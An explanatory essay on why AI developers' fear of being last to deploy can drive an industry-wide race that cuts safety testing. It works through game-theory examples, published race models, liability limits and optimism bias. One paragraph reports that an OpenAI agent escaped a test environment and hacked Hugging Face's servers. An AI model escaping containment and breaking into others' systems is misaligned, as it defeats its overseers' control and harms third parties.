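# Why AI companies that try not to be last to deploy can make everyone less safe

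## What does it mean for an AI company to avoid being last?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete for customers, money and staff. Their models can earn a profit but can also cause severe harm, so each company has to decide how much to test a new model and how long to wait before deploying it. A company that tries to avoid being last matches its rivals' pace because lagging seems worse than the risk of moving early. It may do this even if it has no hope of winning. If all of the companies follow this policy, the industry may end up moving faster, and with less care, than any of them wanted.

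### The companies, and what counts as deployment

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. At the end of 2026, three American companies best fit this description: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts Meta's Llama and SpaceX's Grok some way behind them and says Microsoft and Amazon work heavily with other companies' models.

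Observers disagree about which companies lead. Pejic, who writes about technology and finance, sees a race between Anthropic and Google because he expects OpenAI's losses to make it hard for the company to raise money. About a week earlier, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) had described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models tie at about 174 on a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. When the leaders are this close, a delay of a few months could plausibly leave any of them behind.

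Deployment means putting a model to use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, separate external deployment, to private customers or the public, from internal deployment, in which a developer uses the system for its own work. They also note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, and that outsiders know little about how the companies use them. A developer that holds back a public release may therefore still be keeping pace by using the new model internally. Rivals who judge its speed by its product launches could overestimate or underestimate it.

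### What a laggard stands to lose

A company that deploys late most obviously stands to lose customers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. In the business market, Anthropic already receives 55% of what companies spend on direct access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share, according to a venture capital firm's figure cited by Pejic. Customers can also leave for cheaper open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the pressure on developers to keep them from doing so.

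Investors put their money into companies that win customers. Pejic argues that cash turns almost directly into better models, so a company that investors doubt will have less to spend on its next model, which gives them more reason to doubt it. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its stock market listing and a private placement in late 2026. OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating losses were 24 times as large. Pejic thinks it could now list its shares only at a disappointing price. Mills reports that Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI to exceed $7 trillion over five years, and the developers must earn a profit on it. The spiral Pejic describes is plausible, but it has not yet shown up in the models. OpenAI tied with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index despite its weaker finances.

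Staff are harder to count. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists research talent, along with hardware and data, among the scarce resources that an early mover can secure before others. Companies compete openly for staff. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so.

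A company that falls behind may also lose influence over the rules. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes one panellist's comment that race dynamics encourage the large providers to lobby for deregulation and create de facto standards. That is a single opinion, but it was Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai who spoke to the press after a White House meeting on AI in September 2026, and a company with an outdated model would presumably find it harder to get policymakers to listen.

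### Wanting to be first and fearing to be last

A company can suffer any of these losses even if there is no prize for being first. Companies can hurry because they want to be first or because they want to avoid being last, and discussions of an "AI race" often treat these two motives as one.

Askell and colleagues suppose that each company values second place less than first, third place less than second, and so on. The companies' incentives depend on where the biggest drop in value falls. Suppose that four companies compete and that the places are worth 100, 10, 9 and 8. Each company then has a strong reason to want to be first and hardly any reason to care about the rest of the order. If the places are instead worth 10, 9, 8 and 0, first place is only slightly better than second or third, but all four companies have good reason to hurry because whoever finishes last gets nothing.

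Boarding a plane works like the second set of numbers. Passengers gain nothing by boarding first, since everyone already has a seat and the plane leaves at the same time for all. But the overhead lockers fill up, and whoever boards last may have to give up a bag. So when a few people get up to queue, their neighbours follow, and soon the whole lounge is standing half an hour before boarding. The lockers hold no more bags than before, so most people have stood all that time for almost no benefit. Nobody was trying to be first, and most would happily have sat down again if the others had. An AI developer that hurries to avoid being last does so by skipping testing.

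The distinction matters because the case for wanting to be first is weaker than it looks. Companies that enter a market after the leader can profit from the leader's research, watch how customers react and wait until the regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they accept that a weak reward for being first makes companies less likely to race at the expense of safety. But these advantages help close followers, and a company that trails so far behind that its customers and investors have gone elsewhere gets little from them. Askell and colleagues mention staying just behind the leader as a possible strategy, but they set it aside to study companies that want the lead.

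They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. It may be a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. The fear of falling behind lasts longer than the desire to win in such a race, because no company can win for good but any company can drop out at any time.

Wanting to avoid being last and wanting to be first look similar from outside, since both lead to early releases. But when rivals slow down, a company that only wants to avoid being last can slow down too without losing its position, whereas a company that wants to be first sees a chance to get ahead. The September 2026 calls for a joint slowdown therefore have better prospects among companies that only want to avoid being last. It is hard to tell which companies these are, because most probably have some of both motives, and executives who want to be first have good reason to say they only want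 to avoid being last.

Askell and colleagues observe that a company might release a system it considers worse than building nothing if it believes that losing to a rival's system would be even worse for the company.

### Private loss, social loss and the race to the bottom

The downside risk of a decision is the chance and size of its possible losses. A company's estimate of that risk depends on whose losses it counts. Private loss is the part of a disaster's harm that falls on the company that caused it, while social loss is the total harm to everyone, including the company. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Askell and colleagues use this example because the fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had bought the cars. A company bears losses for harm to such bystanders only if courts, regulators or an angry public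 force it to.

The gap between a developer's own loss and the total harm widens in very large disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, nine tenths of the loss must fall on other people, however strict the courts are. A developer that counts only its own loss will treat a $10 trillion disaster as no worse than a $1 trillion one. Askell and colleagues treat this purely profit-seeking company as a worst case for analysis, and stress that the people who run and staff real companies care about the effects of their products.

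An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant would gain by changing only its own choice. The crowd standing in the airport lounge is in equilibrium because a passenger who sits down alone only loses locker space. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, however. The same passengers could all have stayed seated, and that would also have been an equilibrium if none of them cared much about boarding first.

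A race to the bottom is competition that pushes every participant's safety standards down. It can start when one company spends less on safety and more on speed. This improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their own safety spending to recover. Once they all have, the order is roughly unchanged, but every system is riskier. (The next section models this as a game, with numbers.) Competition does not always have this result. A price war also leaves every seller worse off, but it benefits customers. Drug companies compete to reach the market early too, and Askell and colleagues think these companies avoid a race to the bottom mostly because regulation, liability and customers penalize them for unsafe products. The researchers think these pressures were weak for AI in 2019, when little regulation targeted the technology and few buyers could judge how safe a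 model was.

### Systemic failure, and a legal term that resembles it

A systemic failure affects many companies, users or sectors at once, either through a shared cause or by spreading from one to the next. If hospitals, banks and schools all run on the same model, one fault in it can reach all of them on the same day. Bengio and colleagues warn about this dependence on a small number of models.

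The European Union's AI Act uses the similar phrase "systemic risk" to mean a risk that has a significant impact and is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. A single model can pose such a risk even if every other model works perfectly. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean those that arise from the widespread use of AI across society, including lost jobs and weakened human judgement. Neither definition requires many things to fail together, as "systemic failure" does.

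### The thesis

The argument has two parts. First, each developer accepts some risk to avoid falling behind, and when all of them do this, they can make everyone less safe even if none of them is reckless. Second, each company plans for failures of its own models, so there may be no company planning for a failure that affects many companies and users at once.

The first part rests on a well-known kind of reasoning, and the main dispute is how well it applies to AI companies. The second part still needs to be tested, and it could be wrong in at least two ways. AI systems from different companies might rarely fail at the same time, or the companies might have already accounted for simultaneous failures in their published risk plans.

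### Where the argument came from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is an early mathematical version of the argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. When one team cuts its precautions a little, the others cut theirs in response, and this continues until no team gains by cutting further. The teams do this because they want to finish first.

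Six years later, Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, applied the idea to companies with products, customers and regulators. They described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) was written after ChatGPT had drawn public attention to the AI race. It quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said at the launch of an AI search engine in February 2023, "A race starts today". It argues that companies are competing for commercial survival, which puts pressure on even those that want to take more care. It supports this with industrial disasters, including the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and manufacture in only 25 months and whose fuel tank could explode in rear collisions.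 These cases make the mechanism believable but cannot show how common it is, because they were chosen for having ended badly.

Since then, the fear of falling behind has become a central concern. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. That warning concerns states and may not apply to companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting, even though a catastrophe would hit every player. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) still cites the older works by Armstrong and colleagues and by Askell and colleagues.

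In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winning team's AI can cause a disaster, so the concern about several systems failing together comes from other work. Bengio and colleagues discuss both the pressure to trade safety for speed and the reliance of many sectors on a few models, but they classify the pressure as a market failure and the reliance as a problem of institutional design.

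## How can a sensible choice by each company produce a dangerous result for all?

A company can correctly judge the risk of releasing early, choose its best option, and still end up worse off than if it and its rivals had all waited. A simple two-player game is enough to show how.

### Two companies and one decision

In this invented example, companies A and B have each built a new model. Each must decide whether to deploy now or finish testing first, without knowing what the other will choose. If both deploy or both wait, they split the market and earn $50 billion each. If only one deploys, it earns $80 billion and the other earns $10 billion.

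Each early deployment adds an independent 5% chance of a disaster, and waiting adds none. A disaster costs society 2,000 whether one system fails or both, and each company bears 100 of this no matter whose system failed.

| Choices | A expects | B expects | Chance of a disaster | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| A deploys, B waits | 75 | 5 | 5% | 100 |
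| A waits, B deploys | 5 | 75 | 5% | 100 |
| Both deploy | 40.25 | 40.25 | 9.75% | 195 |

If both wait, each earns 50 and nothing goes wrong. If A deploys alone, it earns 80 but has a 5% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 5, so it expects 75. B earns 10 and faces the same average loss, although it took no risk itself. If B deploys alone, the payoffs are reversed. If both deploy, the chance that neither system fails is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, which leaves a 9.75% chance of a disaster. Each company then expects 50 − 9.75 = 40.25.

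If B waits, A gets 75 by deploying and 50 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets 40.25 by deploying and 5 by waiting. A therefore does better by deploying, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both deploy and get 40.25 each, though each would have got 50 if both had waited.

Neither company has made a mistake. The public does much worse than they do, however. Society's expected loss is 195, and the two companies together bear only 19.5 of it. Nor do the companies sell any more, since they split the market just as they would have if both had waited. (The example leaves out any benefit to customers from getting the models sooner, which would offset part of the loss.)

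This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the idea to two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gains by betraying the other, so both talk, and both do worse than if they had stayed silent.

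Not everyone accepts that AI development has this structure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most or all human mental work) as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects it. It argues that racing increases several risks, may bring smaller rewards than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race. In the example, this would mean that 80 is too high or the private loss of 100 is too low.

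### What changes as the private loss grows

Suppose that each company bears a loss of L in a disaster instead of 100, and everything else stays the same. If the rival waits, a company gains by deploying as long as

80 − 0.05L > 50, or L < 600.

If the rival deploys, a company gains by deploying as long as

50 − 0.0975L > 10 − 0.05L, or L < 842 (approximately).

The two thresholds create three ranges. The table gives one value of L from each, with negative numbers for expected losses.

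| Private loss (L) | Both wait | Deploys alone | Waits alone | Both deploy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 5 | 40.25 | Both deploy |
| 700 | 50 | 45 | −25 | −18.25 | Depends on what each expects |
| 900 | 50 | 35 | −35 | −37.75 | Both wait |

Below 600, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both companies deploy. Above about 842, a company prefers to wait even if its rival deploys, so both wait.

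Between the two thresholds, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each company prefers to wait if the other waits and to deploy if the other deploys. (Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both take part.) With a private loss of 700, a company that expects its rival to wait gets 50 by waiting and 45 by deploying, so it waits. If it expects its rival to deploy, it loses 25 on average by waiting and 18.25 by deploying, so it deploys. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both companies wait and one in which both deploy. Two companies could both deploy, at an expected loss to each, only because each expects the other to deploy.

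The thresholds correspond to the two motives for hurrying. A company earns 30 more by deploying alone than by sharing the market, and 30 divided by the 5% risk gives 600. If it waits while its rival deploys, it earns 40 less than by sharing. Joining the rival would raise the chance of a disaster by only 4.75 percentage points, since the rival's system might fail anyway, and 40 divided by 4.75% gives about 842. Once the private loss exceeds 600, being first is no longer worth the risk, and only the fear of being last can cause a race.

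If being first brought no reward, so that a lone deployer earned 50 instead of 80, the lower threshold would fall to zero. The companies would then be in an assurance game even with a private loss of 100. So what motivates real companies matters as much as the size of the disaster.

The same three ranges appear in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whose two firms can change speed at any time.

### Why the remedy depends on the private loss

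When the private loss is below 600, assuring a company that its rival will wait doesn't change its best choice. Even if A is certain that B will wait, A gets 75 by deploying and 50 by waiting. If the two signed a promise to wait, each would still gain by breaking it, so the remedy has to change what the companies earn or lose.

A penalty for early deployment would do this. With a private loss of 100, a penalty above 25 makes a company willing to wait if its rival waits, and a penalty above 35.25 makes it wait whatever its rival does. Both thresholds are far below the 195 that society loses from the race.

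Making companies pay for disasters would also change their choices, but it could have side effects that the example leaves out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that liability can either raise or lower a model provider's spending on safety, depending on the nature of the costs. Liability gives the provider more reason to prevent accidents, but it also raises costs, which reduces sales and leaves the provider with less business to protect.

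When the private loss from a disaster is between 600 and 842, nobody needs to change the payoffs, because both companies already prefer waiting together to any other outcome. Each only has to be confident enough that the other will wait. A company should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above about 91% for a private loss of 620, about 57% for 700 and about 17% for 800. The assurance can therefore be imperfect, especially when the companies would lose a lot in a disaster.

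A bare promise may still not be enough. At 700, a company that secretly plans to deploy does much better if its rival waits (45 against −18.25), so it too has reason to promise restraint. The rival therefore learns very little from the promise. Companies need evidence they can check, such as reports from inspectors with access to both companies. Abraham and colleagues, whose players are countries, likewise argue that verification can sustain cooperation when both sides think the risks of speed outweigh the advantage of being first. When both sides think the advantage outweighs the risks, attempts to coordinate are likely to fail in a single round of the game.

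It is uncertain which game the real companies are in. Several of their leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep going even with that assurance. If the companies would slow down once they had it, they are in an assurance game.

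*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies are in an assurance game, where each does best to hold back if the others do. In its model, whether this is true depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If the two are equal, the chance of catastrophe must exceed 50% before mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is enough. The post is about human extinction, which would kill the companies' executives along with everyone else. If a disaster kills or ruins only strangers, the loss to the company may be far smaller. The same companies could therefore be in an assurance game over extinction and a prisoner's dilemma over, say, a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals.

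### Five companies

If five companies all deploy early, each adds only a 5% risk, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and society's expected loss rises to about 452. If each company loses 100 in a disaster, its expected net gain is about 27, compared with 50 if all had waited.

A single company can do little about this. If it alone waits, the chance of a disaster falls from about 23% to 19%, which is worth about 4 to the company. But it gives up 40 in earnings, assuming it would still earn 10.

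Having more companies also weakens a remedy that works for two. Suppose the industry must pay for the whole disaster and splits the bill equally. Two companies would each pay 1,000, which is above the threshold of 842, so both would wait. Five would each pay 400. If deploying while the others wait still brings a company 30 more, the threshold is 600, so all five would deploy even though together they pay the full bill.

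This problem would be avoided if the company whose system failed had to pay the whole bill. Each early deployment would then cost its developer between 90 and 100 on average, more than it could lose by being last. But this works only if the company can pay 2,000.

### Why the private loss stays low

A company cannot lose more than it has, so one worth 500 can never reach the example's threshold of 600, and raising damages would not make it wait. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) takes this point from the legal economist Steven Shavell and applies it to small companies that sell automated legal services. These companies can reach thousands of users at low cost but could not pay for even a fraction of the harm from a systematic error. Limited liability further protects shareholders, who can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to cover the company's remaining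 debts.

Insurance can add only a limited amount to the money available for victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the most cover that any one company can buy at about $20 billion. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus for a planned share sale that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

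It is less clear how much bankruptcy matters for the largest developers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expected a sudden $20 billion bill to bankrupt many AI start-ups but not Google or Microsoft. His figures for the start-ups are out of date, since he valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and it has since raised more than that. He treated bankruptcy as the main problem in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) but later changed his mind. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks overconfidence and competition for market share distort their decisions at least as much as the possibility of bankruptcy does. This seems right for a $20 billion accident, but not for one costing many trillions.

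The private loss also depends on who suffers the harm, since outsiders usually need a court or a regulator to make a developer pay. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that had not agreed to take part in the test. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and take any profits it made from them. If the suit succeeds, it will turn some of the social loss into a private one and reduce the reward for moving early. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

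Some of the harm falls on rivals. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry faced a backlash from the public and regulators. Trout expects a serious AI accident to have a similar effect, and thinks this tempts each developer to cut corners because much of the harm would fall on its competitors. In the example, a company that deploys ignores both its rival's loss of 100 and the public's loss of 1,800. Companies may have even less incentive to be careful if they expect governments to rescue them after a disaster. Trout notes that a rescue and a backlash are to some extent alternatives, so a company that fears a backlash has less reason to count on a rescue.

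Anthropic's prospectus shows which losses a company reports to its owners. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also warns that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. In the example's terms, investors read about the 10 and the 100 but not the 1,800. This does not mean Anthropic is indifferent to the rest, because a prospectus exists to inform investors, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to balance shareholders' interests with the public's.

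Lawmakers sometimes deliberately limit how much a company must pay for an accident. In a 2024 paper, Trout recommends following the rules for nuclear power, under which the operator must pay even if it was not at fault, but only up to a limit. The limit keeps the risk insurable, so victims can count on at least some money. But the companies in the example would wait only if the limit were high enough for the risk of paying to outweigh what they lose by being last.

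### When companies misjudge the odds

The companies in the example know that the risk is 5%. If both instead believed it was 2.5%, the thresholds would rise from 600 and 842 to 1,200 and about 1,641. Both would then deploy even if they had to pay for the entire disaster, at 1,000 each.

One company that underestimates the risk can start a race. Suppose the private loss is 700, so that two well-informed companies could settle on waiting. B correctly puts the risk at 5%, but A puts it at 4%. A expects 80 − 28 = 52 from deploying alone, which is more than the 50 it would get if both waited, so it deploys. B would have preferred to wait, but once A deploys, B expects to lose less by following. A's error of one percentage point has moved each company from a gain of 50 to an expected loss of 18.25. If the private loss were 900, A would deploy only if it believed the risk was below about 3.3%, and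 B would not follow.

The more companies there are, the more likely it is that one of them is too optimistic. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study a group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone. All want what is best for the group, and each makes an unbiased estimate of the action's value, with some random error. Because any member can act alone, the most favourable estimate decides the outcome. In one case, the action is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero. A single member would wrongly take it about 16% of the time, but with four members, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

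Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated what the item is worth. Trout applies this to AI and concludes that the developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. Companies can correct their estimates of common accidents by watching how often they happen, but they can't do this with rare catastrophes. Trout adds that founders of technology start-ups tend to be more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than other people.

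Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group share their data, or that each require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. A company that raised its standard this way would lose market share to any rival that did not, so people with a common goal can follow the advice more easily than competitors can.

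The calculation also assumes that the members' errors are independent. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their estimates probably err in the same direction. The most optimistic company would then be less of an outlier, but the companies would be more likely to all be wrong at once.

A company may also move fast because it has more money or better engineers. Amodei, whose company is among the leaders, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. Altman has said only that it is "not zero". If optimism alone decided who moved first, a company run by someone as worried as Amodei should have fallen behind.

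Fear of being last can lead a company to deploy AI systems even if it believes they are very dangerous. Suppose a disaster would cause the company a private loss of 100, and a rival has already deployed. Following the rival adds at most 25 to the company's expected loss, however dangerous it believes the systems to be, because much of the danger is already there. Waiting would mean giving up 40, so the company does better by deploying.

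## Under what conditions do models of the race predict less safety?

In published models of the race, competition can make developers less careful, but what makes this worse varies between models. In two of them, adding competitors usually increases the danger, while in another the danger is greatest with exactly two competitors. In one, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when a company deploys, while in others a large enough risk ends the race. Most of these differences come from assumptions about whose system can cause a disaster and whether a company that holds back can expect its rivals to follow.

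### Skill, hostility and the number of teams

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

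When μ is high, skill usually decides the race, and when μ is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by the same tiny amount, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain, se/μ, equals the cost, 1/n. This gives

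s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. More teams and more hostility both reduce safety, and a greater role for skill increases it.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
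| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If every team knows how capable the others are, the strongest always wins, but it has to cut its precautions enough to keep the second team from overtaking it. Its safety equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions.

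Adding teams makes the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They also see a case for keeping capabilities secret, but admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build. All of this assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm. That assumption fits a race towards one decisive invention better than a market in which several companies sell similar models.

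### Near and distant finish lines

A company that expects to compete for decades has more to lose than the final prize. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W rounds between two developers. The developers split a small benefit, b, in every round according to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize, B. A safe developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but it loses everything with probability p. It also risks being exposed in each round, which would leave it with nothing for that round. The race takes place many times in a population of developers, who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

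In one of their examples, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit per round is 4. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so it matters far more than the regular income. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, and they keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. They therefore earn more than two safe developers unless

p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose that half of the population is safe. A safe developer wins half the prize when it meets its own kind and nothing otherwise, while an unsafe developer wins the whole prize or half of it. Before speed and risk come into it, the unsafe developer earns three times as much. The population settles on safety only if

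p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all the developers would do better if everyone took precautions, but they end up skipping them. Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this range, because developers choose safety anyway above 78% and earn more by taking the risk below 33%.

The result changes if the finish line is a million rounds away. The prize is then worth only 0.01 per round, so a developer depends on its regular income, which it loses whenever someone exposes it as unsafe. With a 60% risk of disaster, the simulated developers are mostly unsafe in the short race and mostly safe in the long one. If the chance of exposure is 50% per round, the model's payoffs favour safety at any level of risk, even when the risk is below 33% and the developers would earn more if all of them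 were unsafe.

A 33% chance of disaster is acceptable in this model because it counts only the developers' earnings. In the main version, the risk-taker alone bears the loss from a disaster, but Han and colleagues report that the thresholds stay the same if the developers share it. If most of the harm fell on the public, the range in which regulation helps would start at a much lower chance of disaster.

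Who competes with whom also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks. When every developer had the same number of rivals, the results hardly changed. When a few developers had many rivals and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected companies. However, their simulations used at least 100 developers, and only a handful of companies develop frontier AI.

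### How far behind the laggard is

A developer that falls behind can give up, wait or gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) examines this choice for two states racing to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's technical knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version of the technology that it understands better, or use a more powerful version that is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

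When hostility is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners, the laggard does not use a risky version unless it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous than one with a clear leader. When hostility is high and the laggard is only slightly behind, it can win only by cutting corners, so the danger falls if it catches up. More hostility never reduces the risk in this model, because hostility is the only reason to cut corners.

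A rule that holds back the second-placed developer could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much that developer fears losing. A company that dreads being last may be most dangerous when it is close behind the leader.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. Suppose a state is using a cautious version with a 2% risk of disaster because the powerful version has a 10% risk. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful version to 5%, and the state switches to it. The powerful version is now safer, but the chance of disaster has risen from 2% to 5%. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. That level is lower when hostility is high, because a very hostile state would have used the powerful version anyway.

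The finding about laggards depends on a large benefit for whoever uses the technology first. It also depends on the laggard knowing roughly how far behind it is, which is hard when its rivals don't release their best models.

### How one eager company sets the level for all

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows why companies may all end up at the same level of restriction, even though they differ in how much they value winning and how much they care about safety.

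His model has N players. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its own version of a technology, and looser restrictions make it more powerful. Somewhere there is a critical level of looseness that triggers a catastrophe for everyone, but no player knows where. Polborn's historical example is the fear among physicists in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If player i chooses looseness xᵢ and the loosest player chooses x*, player i expects

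(1 − F(x*)) × (its share of the contest) × πᵢ − F(x*),

where F(x*) is the chance of a catastrophe, πᵢ is the value it puts on winning and the loss from a catastrophe is 1. Its share of the contest is its own xᵢ raised to the power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. A high α means that a small technical advantage usually decides who wins.

The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Any player with tighter restrictions gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer, so it does better by loosening them to match. The player that values winning most determines how loose the restrictions become, because it has the strongest reason to loosen them a little more.

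If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula for the chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

where π belongs to the most eager player. Take five companies and α = 3. If winning is worth a hundredth of the loss from a catastrophe to each of them, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.5%. If one of the five values winning ten times as much, it rises to 4.5%, and the other four loosen their restrictions as much as the eager one does. This resembles the problem of the most optimistic company, except that here everyone agrees about the odds.

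The formula also gives Polborn's most surprising result.

| Players | Slight advantage matters moderately (α = 3) | Slight advantage is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

In all of these cases, the most eager developer values winning at a tenth of the loss. A developer with no competitors would have no reason to take a risk, and the worst case is two developers competing. A developer that relaxes safety slightly is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, but is just as likely to be killed by it.

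Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they describe the safest equilibrium. Every company dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, because once one company has done so, the others gain nothing by holding back.

The uniform level depends on the assumption that a second careless system adds no risk beyond the first. In the earlier two-company example, a second deployment did add risk, so a company that held back made everyone a little safer. The pressure to match the most reckless rival weakens as each system adds more danger of its own.

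### Why more firms can mean more speed

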